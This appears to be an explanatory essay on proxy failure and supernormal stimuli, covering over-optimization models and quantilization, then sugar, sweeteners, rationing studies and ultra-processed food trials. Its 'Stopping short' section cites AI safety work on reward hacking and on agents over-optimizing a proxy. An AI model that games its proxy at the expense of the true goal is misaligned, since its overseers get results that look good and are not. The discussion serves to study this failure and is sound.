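Markets can correct a failing proxy because buyers stop buying products that fail them, but how well this works depends on how soon buyers can see the problem. John and colleagues retell a probably apocryphal story about a Soviet factory that made millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and one gigantic nail when they rewarded the weight. A firm that had to sell its nails could not have done this, because carpenters would have stopped buying them. A carpenter learns that a nail is useless the first time it bends, but someone who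 buys a cake judges it mainly by taste, which is the proxy in question, and may not notice any effect on health for years.

### Failure by whose standard?

By the standard of evolution, a calorie-free sweetener makes sweetness fail as a proxy for calories, but most people who use sweeteners are getting what they want, which is sweetness without the calories. John and colleagues call this "proxy appropriation", because people exploit the proxy's failure for their own ends, as couples do with contraception. They note that excessive use of sweeteners causes problems of its own. One critic observed that addiction is a success for the brain's dopamine system. In their reply to critics, John and colleagues insist that a proxy fails or succeeds only relative to a particular goal.

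A proxy's failure by evolution's standard therefore matters to people when their own welfare depends on the target it no longer tracks. A hungry forager needs the calories that sweetness used to indicate, while an office worker with a full refrigerator loses nothing when a drink lacks them. But if the same worker eats sweets instead of meals, they miss out on protein and vitamins they need.

People's own goals are harder to establish. In 1988 the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that addicts' drug use reflects their preferences. If people prefer everything they choose, no product they freely choose can fail them. John and colleagues object that this rules out the failure by assumption. Their own account requires only that researchers don't automatically equate choices with goals.

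That requirement is reasonable, but a critic who is free to decide what other people's goals should be can then find a failure in any pleasure. Better evidence comes from the people themselves, for example if they regret what they consumed, or try to cut down and can't. Health measurements can also count, since nearly everyone wants to be healthy, although many people knowingly give up a little health for something they enjoy.

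### What the proxy leaves out

So far the harm has come from the product itself. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Sven Neth, examines a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the harm comes from neglecting everything else.

In Neth's illustration, total value is the sum of two goods, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, and neither x nor y can fall below 0. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness and maximizes it ends up with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If they started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25, but if they started with 2 of each, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25.

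In this model, maximizing the proxy always reduces everything it leaves out to the lowest possible level. If any beauty were left, giving up a little of it would free resources for more happiness, so happiness would not yet be at its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concluded that, under plausible conditions, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse. Neth shows that their conditions don't guarantee this, since the person who started at 2 and 2 came out ahead. Neth instead proposes the condition that the proxy leaves out at least one thing so important that losing all of it would leave things worse than they are now, whatever else improved. Under that condition, maximizing the proxy must eventually be worse than doing nothing.

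Human appetites don't fit the model perfectly. People get full, tire of sweet food and want other flavors, so several proxies limit one another. Neth accepts that using several proxies can help but points out that they may all miss the same important thing. The result also applies only to the long run, and the model includes no competing agents.

A pleasure that is harmless in itself can still leave someone worse off by taking up time, money or appetite that used to go to other things. This harm is easy to overlook. To find it, a researcher has to measure what people stopped doing as well as what they consumed.

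### Stopping short

If moderate optimization helps and extreme optimization doesn't, one remedy is to stop early. In the worked example, stopping at U = 3 gives an expected V of 2.4 instead of the best possible 2.7, while going on to U = 4.8 gives 1.3, so stopping too early loses much less than going too far. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result for AI agents, which it calls "Goldilocks' Law". Under this law, pursuing even a crude proxy can improve on present results if the agent's abilities are limited enough.

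Demski and Garrabrant describe a more exact version called quantilization. It starts with a set of options on which the proxy's average error is known to be small, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction instead of the single best. Suppose the proxy overrates these options by at most 0.02 on average. At worst, all of that error falls on the top tenth, so an option picked from the top tenth is overrated by at most 0.2 on average. For the top hundredth, the limit is 2. With sugar, this means eating one of the sweeter fruits in an orchard rather than the sweetest thing anyone can make.

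The method requires a set of options that someone already has reason to trust, and it isn't clear where that set should come from. People using it are also constantly tempted to narrow the fraction, because each reduction seems to improve the results until they fail, perhaps suddenly.

Stopping short of the extreme also has drawbacks, even when it works. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that limits on the strength of optimization are probably not worthwhile in AI systems, because they would reduce performance generally. Similarly, a person who refused everything beyond the ancestral range would avoid some harm but give up many harmless pleasures.

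It is also hard to know when to stop. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that true results may start to get worse while the proxy is still improving, and recommends an independent source of evidence. Someone eating ever sweeter food can't tell by taste when the benefit has peaked. Neth discusses "chill optimization", which means stopping as soon as things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires knowing whether things are getting worse, and why. Someone whose health declines over ten years may be unable to tell which of many foods and habits caused it.

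Moderation works best when the problem is too much of a real good. It helps less when a signal no longer indicates the good it once did. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) correctly states that weaker optimization can't repair an unreliable signal. For example, a calorie-free sweetener contains no calories in any amount. Moderation also doesn't fully protect people from sellers, who can respond to buyers avoiding sugar by finding another signal that buyers haven't learned to limit.

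## What was a taste for sweetness good for, and what did cheap sugar change?

People taste sweetness through a receptor on the tongue that consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3. Sugar fits this receptor and sets off a signal to the brain. The receptor responds to a molecule's shape, so aspartame and saccharin also set off the signal, even though they supply almost no energy in the amounts people use.

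Sweetness was a useful guide to ripe fruit, because many fruits turn starch into sugar and lose acid as they ripen. Babies are born with a preference for sweetness, and the nutritionist Marion Nestle (2026) notes in *Industry-funded study of the week* that the sugars in breast milk encourage them to suck.

### Animals that lost the receptor

The best evidence that detecting sweetness was useful comes from animals that have lost the ability. Cats are indifferent to sugar, and *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced this to a broken gene for the sweet-receptor protein T1R2. *Diversity and evolution of the vertebrate chemoreceptor gene repertoire* counted 17 separate losses of that gene among meat-eating mammals, compared with six among plant eaters and two among omnivores. Of the 117 meat-eating species examined,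 63 lack it. The pattern remains without seals and whales, which may have lost taste genes because they moved into the sea.

Mutations break genes at random in every species. A fruit-eating animal with a broken sweet receptor misses meals, so selection removes the mutation, but the mutation can spread in animals that eat only meat because they lose nothing. The ancestors of hummingbirds had lost T1R2, a gene for part of the sweet receptor, but according to *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)*, hummingbirds now detect the sugar in nectar with a receptor that originally responded to amino acids.

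Diet does not explain every case. The ferret and the Canadian otter eat meat and still have an intact gene, as *A Matter of Taste* points out. Comparing species also can't show how much sweetness people evolved to like or how much sugar they used to get.

### Honey and the ancestral range

Refined sugar is much sweeter than fruit but only slightly sweeter than honey, which people have eaten for a very long time. *Honey-collecting in prehistoric West Africa from 3500 years ago* describes rock art of bees and honey that is between 8,000 and 40,000 years old. Chimpanzees and baboons also raid bees' nests. The honey figure in the table below is the average from *Compliance Investigation of Honey‐Packaged Food Labels and Claims in Saudi Arabia*, which examined 306 products. The other figures are typical values.

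| Food | Sugar per 100 g |
|---|---|
| Human milk | 7 g |
| Apple | 10 g |
| Cola | 11 g |
| Grapes | 16 g |
| Milk chocolate | about 50 g |
| Honey | 76 g |
| Table sugar | 100 g |

Wild fruits vary more than the cultivated ones in the table, but any juicy fruit is mostly water, so it has far less sugar than honey. A soft drink has about as much sugar as the same weight of fruit, and chocolate falls between fruit and honey. Only pure sugar and some hard candy contain more sugar than honey, so almost everything in a sweet shop is within the range of sweetness our ancestors knew.

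People may simply eat more sugar than they used to. The best-studied comparison is with the Hadza of northern Tanzania, some of whom still live mainly by hunting and gathering. *Oral health in transition* estimates that honey and bee larvae supply 11–15% of their calories, and an interview in Smithsonian Magazine gives a figure of up to a fifth for honey alone. For someone who eats 2,000 to 2,500 calories a day, 11–15% is 73–124 grams of honey, which contains 55–94 grams of sugar.

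British adults ate about 41 grams of sugar a day in early 1953, when the government still rationed it, and about 80 grams by the middle of 1954, after rationing ended (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Exposure to sugar rationing in first 1000 days after conception*). More recently, Navratilova, Whetton and Geifman (2026), in *Dietary sugar exposure in early life*, found that British adults born in the 1950s ate an average of 58 to 59 grams a day of "free" sugar, which means added sugar plus the sugar in honey, syrups and juice.

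| Group | Sugar per day | Sugar per year |
|---|---|---|
| British adults, early 1953 | 41 g | 15 kg |
| British adults, mid-1954 | about 80 g | 29 kg |
| British adults born in the 1950s, recent free sugar | 58–59 g | 21 kg |
| Hadza, honey only | 55–94 g | 20–34 kg |

The rows come from household surveys, diet questionnaires and a rough calculation, so small differences mean little. The Hadza figure is a little high because it includes larvae, but it leaves out the sugar in fruit. The blog Whole Health Source (2012) estimates that berries, baobab fruit and honey together make up 40–60% of the Hadza diet. Today's foragers have metal axes for opening bees' nests, so they may get more honey than people did 100,000 years ago. Even so, it is hard to argue that modern Britons eat far more sugar than any forager ever did.

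The Hadza nevertheless rarely become obese or diabetic, according to *Dietary Transitions and Health Outcomes in Four Populations*. The journalist Gary Taubes argues that sugar is the fundamental trigger of the modern epidemics of obesity and diabetes. A critic he quotes replies that the Hadza eat about as much sugar as Americans do, and that the Mbuti of the Congo didn't become obese even when honey made up as much as 80% of their diet in the rainy season. These cases count strongly against the idea that a sugary diet is enough to make people fat, but they don't show that the same diet is safe for people who sit all day and already have plenty of other food.

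Cheap sugar made sweetness easier to get. A Hadza forager who wants honey has to find a nest, open it and put up with the bees. The supply also varies by season, and honey provides most of the calories in February, berries in July and meat in September. A can of cola contains about 35 grams of sugar, nearly a British adult's daily intake in early 1953. Anyone can buy one on any day of the year and drink it in a few minutes. Getting that much sugar from apples would mean chewing through about 350 grams of them.

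Sweetness also predicts energy less well than it once did. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues) cites recent studies in which sweetness and energy content varied independently across a range of foods. Cheese and potato chips, for example, are high in calories but barely sweet.

### The bliss point

Many people do not keep liking food more as it gets sweeter, contrary to what popular accounts of supernormal stimuli often suggest. In *Effects of Sweet-Liking on Body Composition Depend on Age and Lifestyle*, young adults in Britain and the United States rated sugar water of different strengths, and their ratings fell into three patterns. Across the whole range, some people liked the water more as it got sweeter, and others liked it less. A third group liked it more up to about 86 or 171 grams of sugar per liter, then less.

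Product developers call the best-liked level of sweetness the bliss point. It is generally lower for adults than for children, and it varies by food. *Phenol-Rich Food Acceptability* found that the level acceptable to most people in a chocolate pudding was 119 grams of sugar per kilogram. For their taste tests, Čad and colleagues took the amount in commercial products and recipes as the ideal, which gave 3.1% sugar for a strawberry lemonade, 12.4% for a chocolate custard and 18.2% for a plain cake, which also had a little artificial sweetener.

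Many people's liking for sweetness peaks at a sugar concentration that ordinary fruit already reaches, so a soft drink company that kept adding sugar would eventually lose customers. Companies do best by finding the peak and staying there. The textbook story that a stronger stimulus is more appealing fits only the people whose liking keeps rising, and even for them the evidence supports it only up to the strongest solution they tasted.

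The bliss point limits how sweet people want each mouthful to be, but they can still take too many mouthfuls. Because a drink at the bliss point is easier to keep drinking than one that is too sweet, it doesn't protect people from consuming too much of something beneficial.

### Sugar rationing and later disease

When Britain ended sugar rationing in September 1953, sugar consumption nearly doubled, which suggests that people had wanted more than their ration. Babies conceived a few months apart had very different exposure to sugar, which gave researchers a better comparison than the usual one between people who eat a lot of sugar and people who eat little. In the usual comparison, the effect of sugar is hard to separate from the effects of income, exercise and the rest of the diet.

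Gracner, Boone and Gertler (2024), in *Exposure to sugar rationing in the first 1000 days of life*, used the UK Biobank, a health database of more than half a million people, to compare adults conceived just before and just after the end of sugar rationing. Rationing in early life lowered the risk of type 2 diabetes by about 35% and of high blood pressure by about 20%. Among people who developed these conditions, it delayed diabetes by about four years and high blood pressure by about two. The protection grew with the time a child spent under rationing, especially after six months of age, when babies start on solid food. Exposure in the womb alone accounted for about a third of the protection.

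Zheng and colleagues applied the same method to heart disease in 63,433 people. Those who lived under rationing in the womb and for one to two years after birth had a 20% lower risk of cardiovascular disease and a 31% lower risk of stroke than those who never lived under it. In *Early-Life Sugar Restrictions Reduce Genetic Disparities in Adult Adiposity*, Gracner, Boone and colleagues (2026) looked at obesity. Among people born too late for rationing, those at high genetic risk were three times as likely to be obese as those at low risk. Rationing up to the age of two narrowed this gap by 40%.

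Other things may have changed along with sugar. Amanda Adler, a professor of diabetic medicine at Oxford, suggested in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on sugar rationing in utero and early life* that people may have become less active when rationing ended. Cirillo (2026), in *Reassessing the causal interpretation of the UK sugar-rationing natural experiment*, raised more specific objections to a study that applied the method to cancer. Sweets came off the ration in February 1953 and the sugar allowance rose that spring, so average intake rose from 41 to about 63 grams before September. Babies' ration books included sugar, and the instructions for dried milk called for a teaspoon and a half per feed. Fat purchases rose too, by 12.6%.

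In *Reply to Cirillo*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) moved the cutoff in their cancer study to June and then to March 1953, and their results barely changed. They also found that Cirillo had mixed up units when he calculated a rise in fruit and vegetables, which had fallen slightly. But the rise in fat was real, and they agreed that their results measure the effect of living under the rationing system, not of a known dose of sugar. The same limit applies to the diabetes result. A gradual rise in sugar before the cutoff would probably make the two groups more alike and hide part of a real effect. The extra fat is a more serious problem because it could also explain the difference between the groups.

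An earlier change in rationing gave a different result. The government took sweets off the ration in April 1949, then restored rationing in August. *Prenatal sugar exposure shapes late-life human capital and health* (van den Berg, von Hinke and Wang, 2025) found that people who were in the womb during those months later weighed about a quarter of a kilogram less and ate slightly less sugar. Their rates of diabetes and heart disease were not clearly different. One possible explanation is that a fetus exposed to more sugar develops in a way that suits a sugary environment later.

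Both findings may be right. The 1949 change lasted less than four months and applied only to sweets, and the children then spent their infancy under rationing. Most of the protection that Gracner, Boone and Gertler found came from restriction after birth. But the 1949 result casts some doubt on the smaller effect they attribute to restriction in the womb.

Together, the studies make it likely that a large increase in sugar early in life damages health decades later, though they can't show how much of the damage comes from sugar itself. The people harmed were babies, whose parents chose their food. An earlier working paper on rationing, *The Sweet Life*, proposed that eating more sugar in infancy leads people to eat more of it throughout their lives. Navratilova and colleagues found almost no sign of this. Adults ate the same amount of sugar whether or not they had lived under rationing early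 in life. Those with the longest exposure to rationing rated sweet foods 5.82 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.04 for those born well after it ended. If early sugar does harm, it probably does so by affecting how the body develops rather than by creating a sweet tooth.

### Sweetness without sugar

Artificial sweeteners test sweetness as a signal of energy more cleanly than sugar does, because they taste sweet but supply few or no calories. If the body expects energy when it detects sweetness, it might respond with more hunger when that energy doesn't arrive, and people would then eat back the calories they had avoided.

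Recent trials found no such effect. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) reviews three European research programs. In one trial, people lost weight on a two-month diet, then spent a year either using sweeteners or avoiding them. At the end of the year, the sweetener group was 7.2 kilograms below its starting weight and the other group was 5.6 kilograms below. In another trial, people on a year-long weight program drank either artificially sweetened drinks or water. The sweetened-drink group lost 7.5 kilograms and the water group lost 6.1, a difference the researchers had decided in advance was too small to matter medically.

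In a third trial, people ate biscuits made with either sugar or sweeteners every day for two weeks. Hormones that regulate appetite did not differ between the two. This is weaker evidence about the effects of sweetness without energy than the trials with drinks and whole diets, because the flour and fat in a biscuit supply energy either way. But most people in those other trials were trying to control their weight and had professional help, so people who add a diet soda to an unchanged diet have no reason to expect the same benefit.

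The World Health Organization advises against using sweeteners to control weight. Čad, Appleton and colleagues attribute such advice mainly to studies of what people already eat, in which sweetener users often have worse health. People who are gaining weight are more likely to switch to diet drinks, so their weight gain may be the reason they use sweeteners. The trials avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random, though they can't rule out harms that take longer than a year to appear. One of the review's authors works for Cargill, which sells sweeteners.

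### Does sweet food create a sweet tooth?

The World Health Organization also recommends making the whole diet less sweet, whatever the source. The reasoning is that people who eat sweet things come to want sweeter ones. If this were true, each supernormal product would make ordinary food less appealing and increase demand for the next product. The idea is plausible, since people who eat more salt do tend to prefer saltier food.

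Čad, Mars and colleagues tested it on 180 Dutch adults for six months. They supplied about half of each person's food, and made 7%, 35% or 80% of the supplied items sweet, depending on the group. They told participants that the study was about color, taste and texture, and only 9% guessed its real purpose. At the start and at intervals afterward, participants rated six foods, each at five levels of sweetness.

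The diets did not change how much sweetness people liked. They also did not differ in their effects on how much people ate at a test breakfast, on body weight, or on markers of diabetes and heart disease. The high-sweetness group was supposed to get 40–45% of its energy from sweet foods but reached only 27%. After the trial ended, all the groups drifted back to about 20%. Čad, Mars and colleagues conclude that adults seek a certain balance of sweetness and return to it.

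That conclusion goes a little beyond the result, since people may also have gone back to their usual shopping. The groups differed less than planned, averaging 14%, 21% and 27% of energy from sweet foods, so the trial provides little evidence about extreme diets. It also tested only adults, most of them healthy and well educated. But an earlier trial that asked people to cut their sugar by 40% for three months found no change in their liking for sweetness either. Over shorter periods, eating sweet food can even make people prefer it less. *Sweetness preference and its impact on energy intake and body weight* describes an experiment in which people who ate mostly sweet food for a day tended to prefer savory snacks the next day.

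Nestle objects that the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association and several food companies helped to pay for the Dutch trial. An independent committee oversaw it, and the team published its plan in advance, which limits how far the funders could have shaped the result. She also objects that there are good reasons to eat less sugar even if it does not create a sweet tooth, because it has calories and no other nutrients. This is compatible with the trial, because it varied sweetness while keeping the energy and nutrients in the planned diets similar.

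*Declining trends in sweetness of the diet in the United Kingdom* found that the total sweetness of the British diet fell between 2008 and 2019, while body weight generally rose. Sweetness alone therefore can't explain the recent weight gain. Čad, Mars and colleagues point instead to the energy density of food (calories per gram) and its physical form.

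## Does ultra-processed food act as a supernormal stimulus?

Ultra-processed foods are industrial formulations such as soft drinks, packaged snacks, breakfast cereals and ready meals. They form the fourth group of NOVA, a classification that sorts foods by the extent and purpose of their processing rather than by their nutrients. *Even when calories and nutrients match* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Americans get about 55% of their calories from this group. Several writers have suggested that manufacturers engineer such foods to be supernormal stimuli.

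A stronger response to food can mean more liking (the pleasure of eating it), more wanting (the drive to get it again), or eating more of it. Tinbergen could only count a chick's pecks, but researchers studying people can also ask how much they enjoy a meal. In most trials of ultra-processed food, reported enjoyment doesn't explain how much people eat.

### The 2019 trial

*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reported the first randomized trial of whether these foods make people overeat. Ten men and ten women lived for 28 days in a research hospital run by the US National Institutes of Health. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. The researchers offered each person about twice the calories they needed and told them to eat as much or as little as they liked.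 The meals on the two diets contained similar amounts of calories, carbohydrate, fat, sugar, salt and fiber.

Participants ate 508 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained an average of 0.9 kilograms on it and lost 0.9 kilograms on the unprocessed diet. Body fat rose by only 0.4 kilograms on the ultra-processed diet and fell by only 0.3 kilograms on the unprocessed one, so part of the weight change was probably water. They also ate more salt on the ultra-processed diet, and salt makes the body retain water.

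Yet participants did not rate the ultra-processed meals as clearly more pleasant. Ratings for the two diets differed by 4.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance. Hunger and fullness did not differ either, once the researchers allowed for how much people had eaten. If people overeat these foods because they taste irresistible, participants should have rated the ultra-processed meals clearly higher. But with only 20 people, the trial can't rule out a difference in pleasantness of up to about 11 points. Participants also gave their ratings after the first bite, so the ratings don't measure how enjoyment changed during the meal.

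The effect varied by day. Once a week, participants stayed in a sealed chamber that measured how much energy they burned, and ate menus reserved for that day. On those days they ate almost the same amount on both diets (2,651 and 2,627 calories). Either the setting changed how they ate, or those ultra-processed meals did not lead to overeating. Intake on the ultra-processed diet also fell by about 25 calories a day, and the gap between the diets was 459 calories in the second week. If the trend had continued, the gap would have closed in about another month, but two weeks is too short to tell whether it would have.

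A second research group, Hamano and colleagues, found an even larger difference. In their trial, described in *Ultra-processed foods and calories* (Nestle, 2024), people ate 813 more calories a day on an ultra-processed diet. The group attributed this to less chewing.

The two diets in the 2019 trial also differed in ways that Hall and colleagues had not matched. Ultra-processed foods contain little fiber, so the researchers dissolved fiber supplements in the drinks. With drinks included, both diets had an energy density of about 1.0 calories per gram. Without them, the ultra-processed meals had 1.96 calories per gram, about 85% more than the 1.06 in the unprocessed meals. The second comparison probably matters more, because drinks do little to make people feel full. Participants also ate the ultra-processed meals about 7 grams a minute faster.

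### Energy density

Manufacturers remove water from food to make it last longer, since bacteria grow poorly in dry food. Kevin Hall, who led the 2019 trial, pointed out in an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer (*This scientist studies ultra-processed foods. Here's what he eats in a day*) that this also concentrates the calories. A person who eats the same weight of food as usual takes in more energy if the food is drier.

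Hall designed another NIH trial to separate the effect of energy density from that of hyperpalatable food, defined as food that exceeds set thresholds for certain pairs of ingredients (fat and sugar, fat and salt, or carbohydrate and salt). Participants spent a week on each of four diets with similar amounts of carbohydrate, fat, protein, sugar, salt and fiber. In a late 2024 conference talk, *Unraveling the Mechanisms of Ultra-processed Foods*, Hall presented preliminary results for 18 of the 36 planned participants.

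| Diet | Calories from ultra-processed food | Calories from hyperpalatable food | Calories per gram, without drinks | Extra calories eaten per day (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally processed | 0% | 53% | 0.99 | – |
| Ultra-processed, low density, fewer hyperpalatable foods | 81% | 55% | 1.01 | about 170 |
| Ultra-processed, high density, fewer hyperpalatable foods | 80% | 56% | 1.90 | about 800 |
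| Ultra-processed, high density, more hyperpalatable foods | 88% | 74% | 1.95 | about 1,000 |

The table's last column compares each diet with the minimally processed one. Hall's slides listed differences of about 1,000, 630, 200 and 170 calories, and the three smaller ones add up to the largest only if the diets are in the order shown in the table. Nestle read the 630 calories as the difference between the second and fourth rows, which would not fit the other figures.

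By these numbers, energy density had by far the largest effect. When it nearly doubled, with the share of hyperpalatable food almost unchanged, people ate about 630 more calories a day. On the low-density ultra-processed diet, they ate only about 170 calories more than on the minimally processed one, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet more than 80% of the low-density diet's calories came from ultra-processed food, and it contained many dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. Hall therefore told Bonnie Liebman of *Nutrition Action* magazine that additives do not seem very important for overeating, though the trial did not test them directly.

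The comparison is a weaker test of hyperpalatability than of energy density. Energy density nearly doubled between diets, but the share of hyperpalatable food rose only from 56% to 74%. The roughly 200 extra calories people ate may be due to that smaller change or to chance.

The participants again rated all the diets as similarly pleasant. In a later interview, IFT's *Probing the Gray Areas of UPF Research*, Hall said the trial was finished and that people had still overeaten on the diet high in both energy density and hyperpalatable food, but not on the ultra-processed diet low in both. He gave no final figures, so the effect sizes in the table remain provisional.

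### Eating speed

Soft food takes less chewing, so people can eat it quickly and take in a lot before fullness signals from the gut reach the brain. Forde, Heuven and colleagues (2025), in *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested this in 41 Dutch adults. Each spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet with textures that slow eating and two weeks on one with textures that speed it up. The diets had the same energy density, and participants liked them equally, rating both about 70 out of 100.

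Eating speeds on the two diets differed by 43% on average. Participants ate 369 fewer calories a day on the slow diet, and 37 of the 41 ate less on it. The effect did not fade over the two weeks. Only four people guessed that the study was about texture or eating speed, because the researchers had told everyone it was about protein. The fast diet contained more fat, but the gap was still about 310 calories after correcting for this.

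In the four-diet NIH trial, by contrast, eating speed did not differ between diets whose intakes differed by hundreds of calories. Together with the Dutch trial, this shows that energy density and eating speed can each cause overeating when the other is held constant. The ultra-processed diet in the 2019 trial was both energy-dense and eaten quickly. Neither property is unique to ultra-processed food. Some minimally processed foods are soft too, and Forde and colleagues built their slow diet almost entirely from ultra-processed products.

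### Hyperpalatable food, protein and fast digestion

*Palatable* means pleasant to eat, but the thresholds for hyperpalatable food are based only on its composition. *From scarcity to ultra-processed foods* distinguishes measures of palatability based on people's perceptions from those based on ingredients. Ludwig (2026), in *Are ultra-processed foods too tasty?*, argues that the term leads to circular reasoning, because researchers identified combinations of nutrients associated with overeating, called them hyperpalatable, and then explained the overeating by a tastiness that nobody had measured. Hall accepts that the name may be a poor choice, since people didn't rate meals with more hyperpalatable foods as more pleasant.

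Ludwig's objection applies more to the explanation than to the thresholds, because researchers can still test whether people eat more of the foods that exceed them, whatever the reason. But Ludwig also asks why home-cooked food with the same combinations shouldn't have the same effect. That question is hard to avoid because, even in the NIH menus for the minimally processed diet, more than half of the calories in the meals came from foods that count as hyperpalatable.

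Protein content is another possible explanation. If people eat until they have had a certain amount of protein, they will eat more of a diet that contains less of it. In the 2019 trial, protein supplied 14.0% of the calories on offer in the ultra-processed diet and 15.6% in the unprocessed one. To get the same amount of protein, a person would have to eat 15.6 ÷ 14.0 = 1.11 times as many calories on the ultra-processed diet, or about 290 more for someone who normally eats 2,500. Participants ate almost the same amount of protein on both diets.

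Hall and colleagues calculated that this mechanism could explain at most about half of the extra eating. They also wondered why people short of protein didn't choose the foods with more of it. The four-diet trial makes protein look even less important. Protein supplied 19% of the calories in the high-density meals with fewer hyperpalatable foods and 20% in their low-density counterparts, a difference much too small to account for 630 calories a day.

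Ludwig's own explanation is that processing makes starch and sugar digest too quickly. In one experiment, men ate two equally sweet meals with the same calories, one with fast-digesting carbohydrate and one with slow. Four hours after the fast-digesting meal, they had lower blood sugar, more hunger and more activity in a brain region associated with craving than after the slow one. Fast digestion could therefore cause overeating without any extra pleasure. In a trial of 57 adults that Dolan describes, an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with closely matched nutrients, which partly supports Ludwig's explanation.

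Neither experiment shows how many extra calories people eat as a result. The 2019 trial matched its menus for glycemic load, a measure of how much a food's carbohydrate should raise blood sugar, and people still ate about 500 calories a day more on the ultra-processed menu. Fast digestion may add to overeating, but differences in energy density and eating speed have so far had much clearer effects on how much people eat.

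### Fat with carbohydrate

Foods that combine fat with carbohydrate are the closest parallel to the gull experiments. In a 2018 study led by the neuroscientist Alexandra DiFeliceantonio, people bid more money per calorie for snacks that contained both fat and carbohydrate than for snacks rich in only one of them, even though they liked both kinds equally. The combined snacks also produced more activity in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in reward, motivation and habit.

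High levels of fat and sugar rarely occur together in natural foods. Breast milk is an exception, with about 4 grams of fat per 100 grams as well as sugar, so our ancestors did encounter the combination, at least as babies. Home bakers can also produce it, in a croissant for example. In the trial that Dolan describes, volunteers liked ultra-processed and other foods equally and bid similar amounts for both. The combination of nutrients, rather than processing alone, seems to increase wanting.

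Brunstrom, Schatzker and colleagues, in *Consuming an unprocessed diet reduces energy intake*, looked for this preference in the 2019 trial. They analyzed 1,680 meals again, leaving out snacks and drinks, and recorded how much people ate of each separate item on the plate. They gave every item and every meal a score for how evenly it combined the two sources of energy. If x is the share of carbohydrate in the combined energy from carbohydrate and fat, the score is

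B = 1 − |2x − 1|.

B is 0 for a food with only carbohydrate or only fat, 1 for an even blend, and 0.5 for a blend of 75% carbohydrate and 25% fat. People can also make a blend by combining foods that are not blends, such as bread and butter.

Participants on both diets combined foods into meals that blended fat and carbohydrate more evenly than the individual items did. The unprocessed lunch items they ate scored 0.43 on average for evenness, while whole unprocessed lunches scored 0.74. Ultra-processed lunch items scored 0.65, and whole ultra-processed lunches scored 0.82. Ultra-processed food mostly saves people the work of combining fat and carbohydrate themselves. People also ate more calories in meals with a more even blend. Brunstrom and colleagues found references to meals that combine fat and carbohydrate as far back as the 14th century, so the taste for such meals is much older than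 the food industry.

### Did people choose nutrients on the unprocessed diet?

Brunstrom and colleagues also found that people ate more food on the unprocessed diet, which made them lose weight. Excluding snacks and drinks, they ate 57% more by weight, or about 726 grams more a day, while taking in about 330 fewer calories. All 20 participants ate more by weight on the unprocessed diet. Just over half the weight of the food they ate on it came from items with less than 1 calorie per gram, mainly fruit and vegetables. Participants ate 99% of the blueberries but left much of the pasta, steak, potatoes and cream.

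This is hard to explain if people simply prefer foods with the most calories. Brunstrom and colleagues propose that people have a "nutritional intelligence" that leads them to seek vitamins and minerals as well as energy. In unprocessed food, many of those vitamins and minerals come in fruit and vegetables, which fill the stomach and leave less room for higher-calorie food, an effect the researchers call "micronutrient deleveraging".

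Foods with less than 1 calorie per gram supplied 42% of the vitamins and minerals people ate on the unprocessed diet, but only 5% on the ultra-processed one. Manufacturers often add vitamins to high-calorie foods, so the richest sources of vitamin A among the ultra-processed items were French toast sticks and pancakes. People eating these can get vitamins and plenty of calories from the same food. Pig farmers found a similar effect after they began adding vitamins and minerals to feed in the late 1940s. Their pigs no longer needed low-calorie pasture to stay healthy, took in more energy and grew faster.

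Much of the result also fits a simpler explanation, that people respond to both the calories and the bulk of their food, whether or not they can detect vitamins. The unprocessed food they ate had 1.08 calories per gram, compared with 1.96 for the ultra-processed food. They would have eaten 81% more unprocessed food by weight if they had matched calories alone, and no more if they had matched weight alone. They ate 57% more, which is between the two. They may also have eaten the blueberries because they like blueberries, and they left three-quarters of the side salad, which suggests they weren't looking for micronutrients.

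Brunstrom and colleagues reply that people could have taken in more calories by finishing the pasta and potatoes, and chose other foods. This shows that people weren't trying to eat as many calories as possible, but not what they were trying to do or whether they sensed the nutrients at all.

The analysis is post hoc, meaning it uses data from a trial designed to answer another question. It can show what people ate, because Hall's team weighed every item before and after meals, and it can suggest explanations. It can't show that vitamins caused the choices, since the two diets differed in many other ways. The statistical model accounts for about 88% of the difference in calories, but that doesn't settle the cause either. One of its two main predictors is the share of calories that came from low-density foods, and meals made up largely of such foods tend to have fewer calories whatever made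 people choose them. A direct test would be to add vitamins to the pasta and potatoes and measure whether people then ate fewer vegetables. Brunstrom and colleagues call for further research to confirm their account.

### Healthier ultra-processed diets

The ultra-processed diet in the 2019 trial led to weight gain, but the one in a later trial led to weight loss. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial called UPDATE, which enrolled 55 London hospital staff who were overweight or obese and normally got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. The researchers delivered free food to participants' homes, ultra-processed for eight weeks and minimally processed for another eight, in random order. Both diets followed British guidelines on fat, sugar, salt, fiber, and fruit and vegetables.

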